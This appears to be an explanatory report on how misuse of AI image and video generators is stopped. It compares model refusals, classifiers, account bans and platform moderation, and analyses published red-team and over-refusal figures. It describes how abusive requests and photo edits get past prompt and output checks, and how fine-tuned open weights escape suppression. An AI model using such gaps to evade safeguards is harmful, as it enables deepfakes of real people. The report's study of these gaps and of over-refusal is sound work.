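# Model refusals versus platform enforcement: where misuse of AI image and video generators is stopped

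## What stands between a request and a harmful image in circulation?

AI image and video generators turn a written description, often with an uploaded photograph, into a picture or clip. People use them through chat assistants, phone apps and social networks. People make 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and related products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some requests are abusive, including those for sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them, sexual images of children, and faked news photographs of politicians.

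Four layers of safeguards can keep a requested harmful image out of circulation. The model may refuse to make the image. A classifier, a separate model that sorts material into permitted and forbidden, may block the request or the finished image. The provider may suspend the user's account. A distribution platform, such as a social network, video site or search engine, may decline to host or spread the image.

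Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, groups the same safeguards by function into prevention, embedding, detection and enforcement. Prevention falls to model developers. Embedding means attaching watermarks, metadata or labels, which both developers and platforms can do. Ofcom assigns detection and enforcement mostly to the services where people post.

### From request to picture

In a chat product, a language model reads the request along with the rest of the conversation. Some products then pass a description to a separate image model. In others, the generator is part of the chat model, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards.) OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* explains that this generator can use the chat context and transform uploaded images. The meaning of a request may therefore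 depend on an earlier message or an uploaded photograph, and a checker can learn almost nothing from a line like "now change the background" alone.

The checks run before, during and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that compares the request with the company's policy before the image generator receives it. A second model, the monitor, then examines all text and images going into the generator. It also examines them in combination, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit. After generation, the monitor examines the finished picture, and the user gets it only if it passes. The user can then save the file and post it anywhere, and the provider has little control over it.

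OpenAI calls the earliest of these checks an "upstream refusal", but a separate model makes the decision, so it is a block by a prompt classifier. The user may see the same message whether the classifier blocks the prompt or the chat model refuses it, but the two can fail for different reasons. OpenAI (2025) scored its system for the 4o generator both with and without the chat model's own refusals. A softer outcome is the safe completion, in which the model answers a harmful request with a harmless version of the picture.

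### The main harms

Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) defines deepfakes as AI-generated audio-visual content "deliberately designed to misrepresent someone or something", and sorts them into those that demean, defraud and disinform. In a poll reported in Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences*, 43% of respondents aged 16 and over, and 50% of those aged 8 to 15, believed they had encountered a deepfake in the previous six months. Because the poll measured belief, it would have missed encounters in which the respondent was fooled.

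A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered sexual image of a real, identifiable person, made without their consent. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs shared against the subject's will. The category is not limited to nudity, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) counts pictures that put a real person in a sexualized outfit or pose.

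Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated images. Consent is irrelevant to it, so a provider can ban all of it, regardless of who asks or why. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's video generator, says that OpenAI scans inputs and outputs for CSAM and works with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation, on detection and reporting.

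Political and celebrity deepfakes show public figures doing or saying things they never did or said. The picture itself may contain nothing objectionable. It might show a man in a suit, two police officers and a car.

Recognising each of these harms requires different information. A checker can often identify CSAM from the image alone, although age is hard to judge in borderline cases. Identifying a sexual deepfake also requires knowing that the person is real and did not consent. Identifying a political deepfake requires knowing whether the event took place and how the poster presents the image, and neither fact is in the file.

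### One request, four layers

Suppose someone asks a chat app for a realistic photograph of a well-known politician under arrest.

The model judges a request from the conversation and any uploaded photo. It may recognise a politician's name and decline, or offer a drawing of an invented politician instead. Its response depends largely on the developer's rules. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the chatbot Grok restricted none of the figures, ChatGPT's generator allowed about half, and OpenAI's Sora app was highly restricted. A user refused by one product may therefore be able to get the image simply by switching to another.

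If the model does not refuse, classifiers can still block the request or the result. A prompt classifier checks the text and any upload, while an output classifier checks the generated image or video and can catch a recognisable face that the text didn't name. OpenAI's checks on Sora 2 videos covered frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. None of these checks reveals what the content is for. The same arrest scene could serve a satirist, a film-maker or a propagandist, and OpenAI conceded that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

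Fabricated photographs can also depict real events, so a rule against depicting false events would not catch all of them. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Within hours, a fabricated photograph of soldiers leading him from an aircraft was circulating. A classifier with a live news feed would have confirmed the capture, even though the photograph was fake.

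Account enforcement can draw on a user's record over weeks or months, which the earlier checks mostly lack. Forty borderline requests about the same person are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one. But account enforcement usually comes late. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to picture the arrest of Donald Trump, and posted 50 of the results on Twitter. They went viral, and some people thought they were real. Higgins then told BuzzFeed News that Midjourney appeared to have banned him, and the service also blocked the word "arrested". Neither step could remove the pictures from circulation. Higgins had found them amusing and did not intend to deceive anyone, so even someone who knew his motives exactly could not have predicted the effect from them.

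The distribution platform is the last layer, and it has the fullest view of the harm as it happens, because it can see the caption, who posted the image, how many people are viewing it and any complaints. In the Maduro case it was the only layer left. An X user who calls himself an "AI video art enthusiast" said he had made the picture with AI, and PolitiFact found that it contained SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's tools embed. If a Google tool made the picture, at least one request had passed whatever checks Google applied. One Facebook post of the image was shared 14,000 times. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that a single Spanish-language post on X had 2.6 million views. The official account of Chega, a Portuguese far-right party, also shared the image. NewsGuard, a firm that rates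 the reliability of information, found seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos of the operation that together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days (RNZ, 2026).

A watermark is one kind of provenance signal. It shows that a file came from an AI tool, and often which one, so it can help a platform recover some of the information lost when the file left the generator. Here it helped fact-checkers after the picture had spread, but it was fragile evidence. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, got Google's "made with AI" flag on some versions of the image, and PolitiFact looked for uncropped copies before running its own check.

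| Layer | What it has to work from | When it acts | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Conversation, uploaded photo | Before generation | Consent, the user's real purpose, the later caption |
| Prompt classifier | Request text, uploaded photo | Before generation | The result, consent |
| Output classifier | Finished image, video frames, audio | After generation, before display | Consent, whether the event happened, the audience |
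| Account enforcement | The user's requests, earlier blocks, complaints | Usually after repeated or serious misuse | Activity on other accounts and tools |
| Distribution platform | Post, caption, poster, audience, reports, any provenance signal | At upload or afterwards | The prompt, the source photo, failed attempts |

Consent is missing from almost all of that table because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, so providers have tried asking users instead. In March 2026, OpenAI began letting Sora users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone pictured had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). An abuser can attest to this falsely, and OpenAI applied stricter guardrails to these videos. Sora's "characters" feature offered stronger protection because people registered their own face and voice, chose who could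 use them, could withdraw permission, and could view every video made with them, including drafts. That protection applied only within the Sora app, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Elsewhere, the first reliable information about consent tends to come from the person pictured, when they find the image on a platform and report it.

### When making and posting become one act

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that a person had to take to make and spread a sexual deepfake before generators moved into social networks. The abuser found a capable tool, typically a "nudify" app or website built to undress people in photographs, or a specially trained model. They then obtained a photograph of the target, generated the image in private, and distributed it elsewhere. Each step took skill, money or time, and gave somebody a chance to interfere. For instance, an app store could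 drop the tool, or a social network could remove the post. Because making and posting were separate steps, some images presumably never left the maker's computer.

Grok, xAI's image generator, removes most of those gaps because it is built into the social network X. The source photograph is often already on X, in the target's own post. The user requests the altered image in a public reply, and it appears in the same thread, so a single request creates the image, directs it at the target and distributes it. This design enabled the mass digital undressing of people on X that began in the winter of 2025–26.

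When an output classifier in a private chat app misses a sexual deepfake, one person receives it and must still decide to post it. When the generator posts its results in a public thread, the same miss publishes the image immediately. But a company that runs both the generator and the network has the prompt, the source photo, the result, the account's history and the audience, which are normally split between separate firms, so it is better placed than anyone to connect the layers of protection.

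A company that runs both a generator and a social feed can still keep creation and sharing separate. OpenAI designed the Sora app, which combined the two, in this way. A video reached the feed only when its maker chose to share it, and OpenAI scanned the feed separately from the checks at creation.

Open-weight models are at the other extreme, because people can download them and run them on their own computers without any of the developer's checks. The distribution platform may be the only one of the four layers still in place for images made this way.

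### What "stopped" can mean

Companies, regulators and campaigners all speak of stopping harmful images, and they can mean any of five outcomes:

- The image was never generated. The model refused or made a harmless version, or a prompt classifier stopped the request.
- The system generated the image but did not show it, because an output classifier blocked it.
- The user received the image but could not repeat the act, because the provider closed the account or tightened a rule.
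- Someone posted the image and a platform removed it, after an hour or after a month.
- The user gave up on one tool and made the image with another.

Whether an image is never generated or is generated but never shown hardly matters to the person depicted. Suspending the user's account, if it works, protects later targets but does nothing about the image that already exists. Removing the image limits its audience but leaves any copies that viewers saved. If a user who was refused makes the image with another tool, the first provider can record a success even though the target is no better off.

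Published figures often combine these outcomes. In its Images 2.5 tests, OpenAI sorted results into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images that would have reached the user. It counted an attempt as blocked if the checks stopped it and the user saw no image, whether or not the generator had already made one.

### Why the counts do not add up

Blocks are counted by attempt, bans by account and removals by post. Higgins made 50 pictures with a single account, and they were reposted an unknown number of times. A transparency report would still have counted a blocked prompt, a ban and a deleted tweet in his case as one each.

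Even two counts in the same unit can overlap. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of hostile prompts in the generator's standard mode, in which an automated grader marked 685 of the resulting images as violations. The prompt check flagged 529 of them and the image check flagged 598. These counts add up to 1,127, but the checks flagged only 658 distinct images between them because most were flagged by both.

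A high number of blocks does not show that a system is strong. In tests of one of the Images 2.5 models, the checks blocked 89.1% of attempts to produce forbidden sexual images but only 9.2% of attempts to produce forbidden political ones. Unsafe images would still have reached the user at similar rates, 0.52% and 0.35%. The generator had produced something harmless for most of the political prompts, so the checks had little to block.

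The number of attempts is the figure most often missing. A provider that reports blocking a million requests in a month might have let through a thousand abusive attempts out of 1,001,000, or a million out of two million. If the count of blocked requests doubles the next month, the cause could be a better classifier, more abuse, or the same people retrying. At 4 billion images a week, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would still mean 40,000 images a week.

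Outside researchers also cannot always see what was refused or taken down. Fontana and colleagues analysed public Grok conversations that had produced an image and estimated that about 3% contained a sexualized picture of a real person made without consent. Their sample included only conversations in which Grok had generated something, so it cannot show how many requests Grok refused. In another 1,436 conversations, they could not retrieve the images and could not tell whether users had deleted them or X had taken them down.

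A laboratory test avoids this problem because the tester knows the exact number of prompts, but it is less realistic. OpenAI wrote its test prompts to provoke violations and cautions that the results do not reflect how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

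## How do image models refuse, and how much does that prevent?

A plain image generator cannot refuse in words because it can only produce pictures. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture matching the description is left. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the first Sora video generator as working this way, starting from a video that looks like static. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that works on the same principle and outputs only images. Training teaches such a model to turn noise into whatever a caption describes, but not which captions to turn down, and every run ends in a picture of some kind. Microsoft therefore assumes that image models can produce harmful content on request, even after developers have filtered the training data.

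A developer can still influence which picture comes out. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX family of open-weight image models, had outside testers send its models abusive requests. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that human labellers noted whether a model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured the forbidden parts. Such outputs are the closest a plain diffusion model comes to refusing, and the user gets no explanation.

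Adding a language model changes this, because it can decline a request before any drawing starts, whether or not the generator is part of the same model. The generator in GPT-4o is part of a chat model that can reply in text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers a model that returns both text and pictures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a chat model that writes only text and calls a separate generator, Grok Imagine, as a tool.

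### Limiting what the generator can draw

The earliest safeguard is to keep harmful pictures out of the training data, so the model never learns to draw them well. Before training Sora, OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material, along with some hate symbols. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI used classifiers to reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* describes similar filtering.

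Black Forest Labs works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, to remove known CSAM, and it also filters out several categories of lawful nudity and pornography. It does this because a model can combine features of lawful pictures into an unlawful one, so removing only the illegal files would leave the model partly able to produce such images. Filtering is much less useful against political deepfakes, because politicians, police officers and handcuffs all appear in ordinary news photographs, and a generator trained without pictures of them would work poorly.

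Developers can also suppress a concept after the model has learned it. Black Forest Labs does this with several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), aimed at both text prompts and edits of uploaded photographs. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models before, during and after fine-tuning with nearly 4,000 prompts seeking NCII or CSAM. The fine-tuning cut what the company calls vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The five released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

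Those are large reductions, but the company published its violation rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so outsiders can't tell how often the released FLUX models still comply with an abusive request. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them again or attach a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what a model draws, and the tests did not measure what happens then. Black Forest Labs expects its suppression to raise the skill, data and computing power an abuser needs, but concedes that its evaluation could not test this directly. The company also cannot recall every copy of a model if someone finds a weakness after release.

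### Declining before the image tool runs

A chat model learns from examples when to refuse. xAI first fine-tunes Grok on responses that include reasoning about the company's refusal policy. It then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and penalises bad ones, to both harmful and harmless requests so that the model learns which to refuse. xAI wants Grok to refuse when a request shows clear intent to break the law, but not when the subject is merely sensitive or controversial.

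In 2025, OpenAI measured what such refusals add to the 4o image generator's other checks. It scored the system with prompt and output blocks alone, then with the chat model's refusals as well. It counted images that broke its policies and over-refusals, meaning permitted requests that the system turned down.

| Test prompts | Unsafe images, blocks only | Unsafe images, with refusals | Over-refusals, blocks only | Over-refusals, with refusals |
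|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From human testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| From human testers, violent, abusive or hateful content | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Generated automatically, all topics | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Reflecting real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe images that the blocks had missed, but more than doubled the over-refusals. Both effects were largest for violent, abusive and hateful content. OpenAI allows violence in fiction and hate symbols in critical or educational settings, so the chat model has to guess the context of these requests.

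The last row is closer to ordinary use, and refusals made little difference there in either direction. OpenAI drew those prompts from its safety categories, so the 6.8% is not the share of all ChatGPT images that break the rules. The prompts were also text only, so the row does not cover edits to uploaded photographs, which are a large part of the sexual deepfake problem.

These figures probably understate how much the chat model stops, because they count only refused requests that the classifiers would not have blocked. In a product with weaker classifiers, the same refusals would prevent more.

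### Drawing something harmless instead

Safe completion gives the model an option besides complying or refusing. OpenAI developed its method for text models and described it in Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues' *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The training focuses on whether the answer is safe, whereas refusal training teaches a model to judge what the user intends. The model first learns from examples that reason over the written policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help only indirectly by steering the user to something safe.

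Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful. These results are for text. The method is harder to apply to images of real people, because a viewer can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, whereas a reader can usually tell whether a written answer about chemicals contains dangerous instructions.

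The clearest measurement for images comes from OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations through the product's instant mode and its thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. An automated grader decided whether each image broke the rules by taking the consensus of ten judgements. It found violations in 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) in instant mode and 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode. Both rates describe what the generator made before any check blocked it.

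Thinking mode was thus about 70% less likely to produce a violating image. OpenAI credits safe-completion training, which taught the thinking model to turn abusive requests into safe ones. But thinking mode also has extra reasoning and tools, and either could have changed the images without that training. Comparing thinking models with and without safe-completion training would be a cleaner test, but OpenAI has not reported one.

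There are more thinking-mode images because OpenAI ran the same prompts again after the first run produced too few violations to measure its classifiers. The larger number therefore does not make the test broader. OpenAI also did not report how useful the harmless images were, and an unrelated picture would score as well as a thoughtful alternative.

After classifier filtering, most of the difference between the modes disappeared. Violating images that would have reached a user made up 0.9% of the total in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, because the classifiers caught a smaller share of thinking mode's violations. Thinking mode generated fewer violations, but in this test that made little difference to the people depicted. It would matter far more in a product with poor classifiers or none.

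The later Images 2.5 test suggests that harmless substitutes are much more common for some subjects than for others. One of the 2.5 models showed a safe image for 90.4% of political prompts, 87.7% of hate prompts and 72.9% of abuse prompts, but only 10.4% of sexual prompts. It is often easier to produce an acceptable image from a political request than from a request for pornography. But the 10.4% doesn't measure the generator's own behaviour, because OpenAI's checks can stop a request before generation and may have done so for many of the sexual prompts.

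### Figures from other companies

No other large developer has published figures comparable to OpenAI's 22.0% and 6.7%. Black Forest Labs comes closest, having published relative rates for two kinds of abuse.

xAI reports that Grok 4.20 answered almost none of several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, a violation rate that rounds to 0.00. But the test graded the chat model's replies, and xAI reports no evaluation of the pictures that Grok Imagine makes. The chat result may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it has tools. On AgentHarm, a public test that asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok's violation rate was 0.30. AgentHarm doesn't measure image generation, but it does show that a model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still comply often when asked to act. The card came out in April 2026, after the mass undressing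 of people on X. xAI's later card for Grok 4.5 covers a mainly text-based model that takes images only as input.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) both list data filtering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and product-level filters as safeguards. Both cards give detailed scores for image quality, including scores for infographics, but neither gives a rate of violations or refusals for images.

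Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that an internal team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, passed its findings to the developers and tested again after they made changes. The number of findings "decreased significantly", and those that remained generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. Microsoft gives no numbers. For MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft reports only that safety was broadly consistent with the previous version, which is hard to interpret without knowing how safe that version was.

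Midjourney and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14 out of 100, when researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on transparency in 2025. Neither shared any information about its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), though xAI has since published the Grok 4.20 results. The researchers assessed Midjourney V7, an image generator, and compiled the entry themselves because Midjourney did not submit one, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, but its entry concerned Llama 4, a language model. Meta does not appear to have published comparable rates for its image generator.

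### The cost to lawful requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test made up only of abusive prompts. *OVERT* (2025), the first large benchmark for over-refusal in image generators, therefore includes both 4,600 harmless prompts that only look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, across nine categories. Developers can use both sets to check whether a safer model is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or is just more cautious.

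Some lawful requests fail because the developer forbids a whole class of them, not because the model made an error. When the 4o generator launched, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, so a parent could not use it to tidy up a family picture. OpenAI also added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, in response to artists' concerns.

Other refusals treat people unevenly. Before OpenAI changed its guidance, its model would decline to make a person in a picture look heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, points out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that such refusals implied there was something offensive about those features. Age checks can be uneven too. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people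 from some racial groups, so more pictures of adults from those groups would be wrongly blocked.

Some of what users take for refusals, including OpenAI's "upstream refusals", comes from checks separate from the image model. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that the service would no longer generate even sleepwear, and suspected an overly aggressive filter. If that was right, retraining the image model to refuse less would not have fixed the problem. Such complaints are anecdotes, but they show why the number of refusals users report is weak evidence about the model itself.

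Stricter refusals based on text would also miss many harmful edits. Testers of the first Sora found that it needed stronger filtering to stop people turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. A chat model that can see the uploaded photograph could in principle recognise such an edit before generation, but it would still have to predict what the result would look like.

### Why OpenAI loosened its rules

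OpenAI's DALL·E generators had safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 the company allowed its new 4o generator to depict adult public figures by default. It kept its bans on erotic images and other prohibited material, tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and let public figures opt out of being depicted. OpenAI argued that the change would permit educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

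Jang's more general defence was that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create. She thought people easily fixate on the worst case and undervalue small everyday benefits such as a good joke, and that nobody counts the useful things that go unmade because a model refused. She did not want OpenAI to judge which public figures were important enough to protect, so it would let them decide for themselves by using the opt-out list. She made an exception for minors, for whom OpenAI chose stricter protection. OpenAI had another reason to relax some rules, because film-makers and artists who used Sora early needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than a general chat product offered. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that rivals such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions and might also be putting pressure on OpenAI.

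Critics answered that a more powerful generator called for more caution. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned that a tool easier to use, more realistic and less censored would make the deepfake problem worse, and noted that pictures of public figures were already appearing in large numbers. It also doubted the opt-out, since politicians seemed either to have decided against it or not to know about it.

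Another weakness of the opt-out is that it covers only people the model can already depict, which in practice means people well known enough to appear often in its training data. It doesn't protect a schoolteacher whose former partner uploads her photograph. She depends on the rules against sexual and abusive content, and on how well the model and the classifiers apply them to edits. OpenAI loosened some of those rules at the same time, becoming more permissive in borderline cases between bullying and self-deprecating humour.

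OpenAI's error rates support Jang's view that refusals can have significant drawbacks, since the chat model refused many permitted requests for each modest gain in safety. But the error rates can't settle the dispute over public figures, because the tests count an image as unsafe only if it breaks OpenAI's own policy. Once the company permits realistic pictures of politicians, the tests may count a fake that fools thousands of people as safe, and a refusal to draw it as an error.

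## How much do prompt and output classifiers catch?

In OpenAI's own April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt and output classifiers together caught 96.1% of the violating images that the generator made in its standard mode. The test used hostile prompts, and OpenAI did not report how many permitted images the classifiers would have blocked. Outside tests of similar tools have found much lower catch rates for some kinds of content.

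### From word lists to written policies

The simplest prompt check is a list of forbidden words. It is fast and cheap to run, but it ignores context. When Midjourney blocked the word "arrested" after the Trump pictures, it also blocked crime novelists and history teachers who used it. A list also misses any harmful request that contains none of its words. Companies still use lists alongside other checks. OpenAI adjusted Sora 2's blocklists after outside testers probed the system, and its *CSAM guidance* recommends keyword blocking to developers as an added measure.

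People label many texts or pictures as permitted or forbidden, and a classifier learns from these examples to score new material for each type of harm. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of violating items that the check catches, but it also blocks more permitted material. Some tools return only "safe" or "unsafe", and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which introduces an image classifier, calls this a serious limitation because services differ in how much risk they can accept.

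A classifier can only find the harms that its developer has defined. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that other companies can build into their products. It has 13 categories, but only six apply to images, and they cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. The category for sexual content involving minors applies only to text. No category covers deception or the use of a real person's likeness, so a company that relied on this tool could block a fake nude of a real woman for being sexual but would not learn that it was a fake of a real person.

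A model that screens text well may still screen images poorly. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several guard models, which screen material for other AI systems, on images without accompanying text. It scored them using F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and runs from 0 to 1. LlamaGuard3-Vision scored 0.1875 on violent images and 0.0025 on images of weapons. Some other guard models that did well on text also did badly on the images.

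The newest checks, including OpenAI's image monitor, use a multimodal model (one that handles text and images) to reason about a written policy before giving a verdict. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without labelling thousands of new examples. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a text model that also reasons from a written policy, says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which matters to a company whose users make billions of images a week.

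Services can detect known CSAM by comparing uploads with the digital fingerprints of earlier abusive files, but a newly generated image has no match, so only a classifier can catch it. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build one. Some developers train on real abuse material, usually through an organisation with legal access to it. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, so they don't have to handle images that are mostly illegal to possess. The combined method can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit, whereas a model trained on real cases can pick up other signs.

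### A prompt check has to guess the picture

A prompt classifier has to predict whether a request will produce an unsafe image before the image is generated. *InGuard* (2026) tested prompt classifiers with several open-weight generators. The classifiers caught about 93% to 99% of the unsafe cases, which included pornography and gore, but they also flagged 35% to 49% of the requests that had led to a safe image.

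Those false alarms don't predict how often ordinary users would be wrongly flagged, because most of them never request borderline content. Many of the flags may also have been reasonable, since a user can ask for gore and get a harmless picture because the generator drew it badly. Blocking that request is a mistake only if the provider wants to stop harmful images but not harmful requests. An output check examines the finished picture, so it doesn't have to guess from the prompt what the picture will show, but by then the provider has paid to generate it.

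### What video adds

A check on a video's frames alone would miss a threatening voice-over. OpenAI screened both the frames and the audio transcripts of Sora 2 videos, and each video had to pass a CSAM classifier and a reasoning monitor before a user saw it.

At Sora's launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of all videos and of photographs showing realistic people, and it blocked videos of real people who had not registered their own likeness with the app. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, Sora applied tighter thresholds to every later video based on that upload. Classifiers cannot detect whether a person has consented, and these rules partly made up for that by keeping out most real people's likenesses unless they had opted in.

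OpenAI tested the output checks by running thousands of hostile prompts through a version of Sora 2 that it had trained to comply with everything. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos the checks caught and how many of the permitted ones they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos caught | Permitted videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
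| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The self-harm check missed the fewest unsafe videos and wrongly blocked the most permitted ones, which is what a low threshold for blocking would produce. A difference in threshold can't explain why the checks did better on both measures for sexual videos that used someone's likeness than for those that didn't. Perhaps fewer sexual videos of real people are borderline cases.

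The political figure covers only persuasion that OpenAI forbids, so it leaves out videos that deceive people without being persuasion of that kind. The table also has no row for sexual content involving minors, although OpenAI says it scans for such content.

### Two checks on the same 685 images

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 is more informative because OpenAI scored the prompt check and the image check separately on the same pictures. Each rate therefore shows what that check would have stopped by itself.

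In standard mode, the image check caught 87.3% of the 685 violating images and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. These figures imply that both checks caught 469 of the images, only the image check caught 129, and only the prompt check caught 60.

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
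| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

With both checks, 27 violating images reached users. Without the prompt check, 87 would have, and without the image check, 156 would have. The image check therefore prevents more misses, but adding the prompt check still cuts them by more than two thirds.

The image check's recall also depends on where it is measured. In the live product, the prompt check runs first, so only the 156 images in the second column would reach the image check. It would catch 129 of those, or 82.7%. A company that measured recall in live use would report this lower figure for the same classifier.

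### When both checks miss the same image

A second check adds most when it fails on different images from the first. The image check missed 12.7% of the violations and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, the share that both missed would be the product of those rates:

0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9%

If the two checks' misses were independent, both would miss about 20 images. Both actually missed 27, or 3.9%, roughly a third more. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed.

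With only 27 cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the errors were independent. But the two checks probably do tend to fail together, because one company built both around the same policies, and a gap in those policies or in the training data may affect both. If neither model recognises a minor politician, for instance, neither will treat a fake of that politician as a picture of a real person.

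Errors can also be correlated because a test mixes easy and hard material. Suppose that two checks each miss 5% of sexual images and 40% of images about fraud, that their errors are independent within each type, and that a test contains equal numbers of both types. Each check then misses 22.5% of all the images. If their errors were independent across the whole test, 5.1% of images would get past both checks. The actual figure is 8.1%, the average of 0.25% for sexual images and 16% for fraud images.

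Mistakes by the grader could have the same effect. If the grader wrongly labelled a harmless picture as a violation, both checks would probably let it through, and it would count as a shared failure. Some of the 27 may have been mislabelled this way.

Correlated errors limit what a provider can gain by adding more classifiers. A third model that examined the same picture under the same policy would probably catch fewer of the 27 than its overall recall suggests. A check that used different information, such as the user's earlier requests, would have a better chance of catching them.

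The checks did worse in thinking mode. The image check caught 357 of 464 violating images (76.9%), and the prompt check caught only 222 (47.8%). The prompt check caught 49 images that the image check missed, so together they caught 406 (87.5%) and missed 58.

The drop from standard mode happened because each check missed more on its own, not because of shared failures. If the checks' errors had been independent, the miss rate would have been 12.0%, close to the actual 12.5%. OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, so the most likely explanation is that thinking mode had already turned the more blatant requests into harmless images, leaving the classifiers with subtler violations. OpenAI also ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode, so a few difficult prompts could account for many of the 58 misses.

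Recall is a poor way to compare products because a generator that produces fewer obvious violations leaves its classifiers with unsafe images that are harder to detect. The classifiers' recall can then fall even though users see no more unsafe images than before.

### Images 2.5: fewer unsafe images, perhaps

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for its two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. Unsafe images would have reached the user in 1.09% of hostile attempts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

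Sunburst's rate of unsafe images shown is a third lower than the old model's, but the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the models using McNemar's test, which takes the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes and measures whether they favor one system more than chance would explain. OpenAI found no significant difference in unsafe images shown, either overall or in any policy area. The new models did produce harmless images significantly more often, in 77.0% and 79.4% of attempts against 75.2% for the old model, so the checks had less to block.

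The results for Sunburst vary a great deal by subject:

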